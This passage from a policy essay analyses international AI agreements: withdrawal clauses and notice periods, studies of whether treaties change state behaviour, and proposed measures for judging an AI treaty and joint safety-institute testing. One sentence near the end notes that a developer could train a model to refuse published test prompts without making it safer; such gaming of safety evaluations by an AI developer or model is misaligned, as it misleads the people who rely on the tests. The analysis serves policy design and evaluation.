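Finke thinks Article 62 might apply if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. That seems doubtful, because anyone who drafts an AI treaty foresees rapid progress. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to end a treaty with Czechoslovakia about dams on the Danube, partly because new environmental knowledge had not been completely unforeseen. Drafters who want a sudden technical jump to justify withdrawal should write that into the treaty.

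The Vienna Convention also offers an alternative to leaving. Under Article 60, a state especially affected by a serious breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. B could stop admitting A's inspectors until A resumed its tests, while B's duties to C and D continued. D has the same right, but using it would have little effect on A.

Many arms treaties let a party leave if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which strictly limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, had such a clause. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, saying that the treaty kept the United States from protecting itself against terrorists and rogue states. Russia called this a mistake and declared itself free of another arms treaty that had never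 entered into force, but the United States faced no other real penalty.

North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty was much less orderly. The treaty requires three months' notice (Finke wrongly gives six). North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving at once, since only one day of the old notice remained. Many parties never accepted the withdrawal. The UN Security Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test.

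The United States' far greater power only partly explains the different treatment. It followed the agreed procedure and left to build defences, whereas North Korea left to build bombs after breaking its inspection duties. North Korea still kept the plutonium it had produced as a member. An AI agreement should require a departing state to return equipment it received for joining and to settle complaints about its earlier conduct. Requiring the return of a model's weights would not be useful, because nobody could be sure that no copy remained.

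### Four months' notice

Finke recommends an agreement that limits training compute for five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

The four-month notice period is based on a hypothetical emergency in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, has acquired enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members need enough time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre takes 12 months, but the fastest completed frontier facility took only about four. A member that gives notice when construction begins will therefore be free to exceed the limit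 by the time the centre is finished.

A four-month notice period is short but not unusual, since about 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had one that short or shorter. Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, and cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. However, that treaty allowed parties to leave, and Japan withdrew under that provision.

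The calculation works less well when the sudden jump comes from better methods and requires no new construction. Suppose the four states have a limit on training compute, and B finds a method that gets ten times as much out of each chip. B can use it on its existing machines without exceeding the limit, so A has no breach to complain about. In the table, each state needs three months to train a model, and A already has the machines for a larger run but must finish its notice period before starting it.

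| B's jump | A gives notice | B's model is ready | A's model is ready | A's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data centre, built in four months | Month 0 | Month 7 | Month 7 | None |
| The same, but A finds out late | Month 2 | Month 7 | Month 9 | 2 months |
| New method on existing chips | Month 0 | Month 3 | Month 7 | 4 months |
| The same, but A learns of it from B's finished model | Month 3 | Month 3 | Month 10 | 7 months |

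In the last case A loses seven months, roughly the lead Finke assumes American models have over Chinese ones, and A's generals would dislike that outcome.

A shorter notice period would help A here, but it would help B just as much if B wanted to leave by surprise. It would also give D less time to replace any services that A supplies only to members. A better response to a new method is to change the limit quickly. The members could meet within two weeks of a credible report, and the technical body could lower the compute limit for everyone in the meantime. B would object that this takes away what its engineers have just achieved. The members could offer B something in return, or let A match B's advance for a fixed period without leaving.

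None of this matters much for the 30-day testing rule. If A gave notice of withdrawal in order to release an urgent model without tests, it would have to wait four months, but it could test the model in 30 days and release it three months sooner.

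## Judging whether an agreement has changed anything

If A stays in the agreement and its companies examine every frontier model for 30 days, its government can report perfect compliance. But the companies might have spent 30 days on each model anyway. To judge the agreement's effect, we have to compare what A did with what A would have done without the agreement, and nobody can observe what A would have done.

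Suppose 20 states sign a testing rule and 18 of them test their models. If 17 would have done so anyway, the agreement explains testing in at most one state. It may account for less, because an accident or an election could also have changed that state's policy.

If those 5 points came from a change in a state like D, which trains no frontier models, almost nothing has improved. If they came from a change in A, most frontier compute is now under a testing rule that A would not otherwise have had.

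### Good compliance and easy promises

In 1993 the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states usually keep their treaties and seldom break them on purpose. They blamed breaches on unclear texts, states' limited capacity, and social or economic changes beyond governments' control. They recommended better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state was doing. They distrusted sanctions, partly because only major powers can impose them alone.

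In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agreed that states generally comply with treaties but thought this proved little about cooperation. They imagine a school board member who attends 15 concerts in each of two districts, one of which has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She hears about as many mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals now play easier music. Governments also choose what to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break, so high compliance may only show that they made commitments that were easy to keep.

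Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, a 30-day testing rule is very shallow for a company that already tests for 28 days.

A model of two countries shows why the depth of an agreement matters. Without a treaty, each charges the other a tariff of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits. A country can punish cheating only by raising its own tariffs again. With the numbers in the model, threatening to do this for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even threatening to do it permanently cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Other payoffs would give other percentages, but deeper agreements would still need stronger enforcement.

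Some states may breach an agreement because they can't comply, and others because they are unwilling to. If D fails to test an imported model, its lack of testers is enough to explain the failure, but the same explanation is hard to believe for A, which employs 200 testers. Drafters can check whether incapacity is the cause by sending D testers. If D still doesn't test, they should look for another cause.

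### The argument over one IMF rule

The best-known attempt to separate a treaty's effect from states' reasons for joining concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. A government that accepts it promises not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions with foreigners. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent. The Fund neither rewards acceptance directly nor punishes refusal, so if behaviour changes, the promise itself is a plausible cause.

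Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, used yearly data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997 and found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than comparable non-signatories. She attributed this to reputation, since a government that broke a legal promise would lose the confidence of markets.

The Fund, however, usually encouraged countries to sign after they had removed most of their restrictions. Using the same data, von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, found that the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over about four years before signing. She compares the problem to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. If the sick take it and the healthy don't, comparing the two groups afterwards reveals little about the drug's effect.

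Von Stein built a statistical model that allowed for unmeasured motives, such as a belief in open markets, that could lead a government both to sign and to comply. The estimated effect fell to 13 points for countries in their first year without restrictions and almost disappeared after that. She concluded that Article VIII mainly screened for countries that were likely to comply and did little to constrain them afterwards.

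In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, a reply in the same journal issue, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain, because a government that signs sincerely may later be tempted to break it. They also faulted von Stein's statistics. When they removed her correction for unmeasured motives but kept her other choices, the estimate for the first year rose only from about 10 points to 14. Most of the gap between her result and the original therefore came from those other choices, especially how she allowed for the time since a country's last restriction.

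They matched each new signatory with a similar country that had not signed. The two countries in each pair had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and were similar in other ways, including some signs of political will, such as membership of the world trade system. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 new signatories. They estimated that signing reduced the chance of restrictions in the following year by 24.2 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 3.9 to 43.1, so the true effect could be small or very large.

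Simmons and Hopkins also pointed out that a treaty can cause early compliance, if governments change their behavior because they intend to sign. In the example of 20 states, suppose three of the 17 that "would have tested anyway" had started testing only to prepare for the agreement. Then 14 would have tested without it, and the agreement could account for four states, or 20 percentage points. The baseline therefore has to describe a world without the negotiations as well as without the treaty.

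Matching can allow only for differences that researchers have measured. Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, illustrate this limit with a study of American voters. Researchers used matching to compare people who were on a list to receive a telephone call urging them to vote, but never received one, with people who were not on the list. Turnout still differed by 5.6%, which the calls could not have caused because neither group received one.

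Braumoeller and colleagues then reanalysed Article VIII with a more flexible version of von Stein's approach and concluded that both sides were partly right. Signing made signatories 5.9 points less likely to impose restrictions, and the effect lasted about a decade. Signing would have reduced the likelihood for non-signatories by more, 10.5 points, which suggests that states signed partly according to how easily they could comply.

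| Study | Estimated reduction in the chance of restrictions | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Up to 27 points | Fades within about five years |
| von Stein | 13 points | First year without restrictions |
| Simmons and Hopkins | 24 points | Year after signing |
| Braumoeller and colleagues | 6 points | About ten years |

Four careful analyses of largely the same data thus give estimates of the effect that differ by a factor of more than four. All four show some effect, so it is reasonable to believe that signing mattered. But a government that wanted to claim or deny that an AI agreement had succeeded could probably find a respectable method that supported its position. The parties should therefore agree on the method before they see the data.

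Evaluators should also repeat the assessment when governments change. Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009) found in *When Preferences and Commitments Collide* that a shift to the left or right in the party politics of a country's executive affected whether the country kept commitments to open its capital markets.

### What 224 studies found about treaties

The broadest review is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022). They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Of these, 82 gave enough detail for the reviewers to combine their results, which covered 53 treaties.

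In a review of international treaties, only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The reviewers found no measurable benefit on average from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. The worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which studies associated with an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they will face few consequences for breaches.

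In agreements outside trade and finance, enforcement, including financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies, was the only design feature associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. If the same is true of AI, inspections will achieve little unless members act on the findings.

Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also seemed more effective. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five. This favours starting with A, B and one or two others, though small groups may do well simply because their members already agree. Effects were larger around signing than after ratification, so the negotiations themselves may change behaviour.

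The reviewers' published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists policy field, enforcement and number of parties among the main comparisons planned in advance, so the reviewers are less likely to have searched the results for a striking pattern. But the finding on enforcement still has the problem von Stein described. Governments decide which treaties will have sanctions, and they may accept sanctions mainly where they already intend to comply.

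The review has other limits as evidence about treaties in general. More than 250,000 treaties exist, and researchers have studied a tiny and probably unusual share. An average near zero can include successes, such as the ozone regime. To combine results as different as trade volumes and child labour, the reviewers converted each into a score for its distance from zero relative to its uncertainty. A tiny effect in a very large dataset can get a high score, so the scores don't show which treaties did the most good.

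Evidence on voluntary agreements is also discouraging. The World Health Organization's voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad is meant to protect countries that are short of them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports interviews in four high-income countries four years after the code was adopted. Most interviewees said the code had not significantly changed their country's policy. Interviews 11 months after adoption had produced much the same answer.

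Studies that compare effects on strong and weak states are harder to find. The Article VIII studies compare signatories with non-signatories, whatever their power. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, a study of the 2003 tobacco treaty, comes closer because it reports results by income group. It separates the effect of having a treaty from that of the policies the treaty recommends. The study found no significant change in the worldwide decline in cigarette consumption after 2003. However, consumption per adult was lower than forecast from earlier trends in high-income countries and higher than forecast in low- and middle-income ones, possibly because tobacco companies turned to markets with weaker rules. Income is also a poor measure of power, since the second group includes China, where people smoke about 40% of the world's cigarettes.

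### Four tests for an AI agreement

These studies suggest asking what changed, for whom, and compared with what. For an AI agreement, that means four questions:

| Question | Data needed | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Did a leading state do something costly that it would not otherwise have done? | Testing times, delayed or altered releases, plans from before the negotiations | Developers and safety institutes in A and B |
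| Did weaker states gain information, testing ability or remedy? | Time from incident to warning, testers still in post after two years, compensation paid | Developers for incidents; D's ministries and courts for the rest |
| Did dangerous activity move elsewhere? | Chip sales, rented computing, large training runs outside the agreement | Chip makers, cloud companies and host governments |
| Did the standard keep pace with capability? | How many of the models that testers found dangerous were under the rule | Safety institutes and the agreement's secretariat |

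Suppose developers in state A tested each frontier model for an average of 22 days before the agreement and 31 days afterwards. Some of the 9-day increase might have happened without the agreement. Smaller models, which the agreement's testing rule does not cover, offer a comparison. If testing of those rose from 5 days to 8, the general trend may explain 3 of the 9 days, which leaves 6 for the agreement. This assumes that testing times for both kinds of model would otherwise have risen by the same number of days. The estimate would be too high if frontier models were becoming dangerous faster than smaller ones, since developers might then have tested them for longer anyway. It would be too low if developers also applied the new rule to smaller models.

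As a second check, researchers could look at something the agreement could not have affected, such as A's aircraft inspections, just as they could look at the voters who never received a call. If the inspections improved just as much, A's government may have become more careful about safety in general.

**Gains for weaker states.** A treaty could easily be credited with an improvement that had another cause. After recording the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, OpenAI took at least 29 days to warn the government, but it reported a later breach within 48 hours. If a treaty with a 72-hour reporting limit had taken effect between the two incidents, it would have seemed to cut the delay from 29 days to two. No such treaty existed, and the pressure on OpenAI after the first breach probably explains much of the improvement.

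The number of testers that donors train is also a poor measure of D's testing ability, because many may leave. A more useful measure would be whether D's remaining testers can find a fault deliberately planted in a model.

An agreement may push large training runs into non-member states instead of preventing them. Suppose members' runs fall from 20 a year to 14 while runs elsewhere rise from 2 to 6. If developers moved the four extra runs to escape the rule, the agreement has prevented two runs, not six. Customer records could show whether the same companies paid for the runs elsewhere. Evasion can also happen inside member states, as when navies turned to cruisers, which the Washington treaty's battleship ratios did not cover.

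An agreement's standard should keep pace with new models. Suppose independent testers find ten models a year that can break into a protected network. If the rule covered nine of them in its first year and four in its third, the standard has fallen behind, even if every party complied fully in both years. This test requires examining models below the threshold too, to find the ones the rule missed.

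Companies and governments in A and B hold most of these data, so D would have to accept their account of whether the agreement had helped D. The treaty should therefore require developers to deposit two years of testing and incident records with the secretariat before it takes effect. Those records would make it harder for a government that wanted credit for a large improvement to make the earlier period look worse than it was.

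### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention has not entered into force, so it is too early to assess its effects fully. But governments may already have changed their behaviour because of the negotiations or because they signed it.

The evidence that the convention has led to any burdensome change is weak. The European Union, the only party to have ratified, will rely on its AI Act, which became law before the convention opened for signature. The EU seems to have promised what it already does, although negotiators worked on the two texts in the same years and talks on one may have influenced the other.

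The United States signed the convention in September 2024. Four months later, a new president revoked the executive order that had required developers to report very large training runs. The convention did not require those reports, so revoking the order did not breach it. But signing did not preserve the closest thing the country had to a federal safety duty for frontier models. The reversal came with a change of government, as one would expect from the research on capital markets.

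Weaker states have gained little measurable benefit, since nobody can yet rely on the remedies the convention calls for when AI systems violate human rights. The convention is unlikely to drive AI development elsewhere, because it sets no limit on training that a developer could escape by moving. It also has no technical threshold that could become outdated. Its broad principles may stay relevant, but they don't specify which new models a developer should test.

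Official reports will not fill the gaps soon, because each party has two years to submit its first and some may not arrive before 2029. In the meantime, researchers could compare new AI laws in signatory countries with those in similar countries that have not signed. Schwab and colleagues counted binding rules in July 2026, and researchers could use that count as a baseline for later comparisons. However, it came almost two years after the first signatures, too late to show what the first signatories did before signing.

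### Joint work by the safety institutes

The safety institutes' 2025 joint testing exercise probably produced information that would not otherwise have existed, at least not so soon. Participating countries learned how two models behaved in ten languages. Some institutes would have tested models anyway, since that is their job, but few would have paid for so many translations.

There is no comparable evidence that anyone used it. A ministry might have read the report and bought a different model, or a developer might have fixed the weaknesses. To find out, the institutes could repeat the test on later versions of the models and add languages that the first exercise left out. If harmful answers fell by 15 points in the original languages and 12 in the new ones, probably no more than 3 points of the drop in the original languages could be attributed to the exercise. The institutes should keep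 some prompts secret, because a developer could train a model to refuse the published ones without making it safer in general.

The exercise required little of a leading state. Anyone could download the two models, so no developer had to open a closed system or delay a release. It also created no duty that a developer could avoid by moving abroad.

The network could keep up with new models more easily than a treaty can, because the institutes can change a test without asking parliaments to ratify it. A simple measure of whether the network keeps up would be the number of months between a model's release and the publication of the institutes' results. If buyers have already moved to the next version by then, the results are mainly useful for improving the testing method.

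### What treaty statistics cannot show

Simmons and Hopkins followed each country for six years: the four years before signing, the year of signing and the year after. This is a reasonable period for studying payment restrictions, which were much the same in the sixth year as in the first. But if AI training efficiency triples every year, the same chips can do the work of 729 times as many after six years, so a study of that length would compare rules for very different systems. An effect that takes five years to appear might also come too late to matter.

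Another problem is that AI has only two leading states, whereas the Article VIII studies could compare more than a hundred countries. If A starts testing more thoroughly, there is no similar country to show what A would have done without the agreement. B is not a fair comparison, because B reacts to what A does. Better statistics cannot solve this. Researchers would need evidence about particular decisions, such as internal messages showing that a company delayed a model's release from March to April because of the treaty, but few companies will share such evidence willingly.

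Treaty statistics are also least informative about rare disasters. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year without an agreement and 1% with one. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years is then about 82% without the agreement and 90% with it. Ten years without a catastrophe would be only slight evidence that the agreement had worked, even though it had halved the annual risk. One catastrophe would not prove that it had failed. Governments will have to rely on intermediate measures, such as how many dangerous models testers caught before release, which are only indirectly related to the harm they want to prevent.
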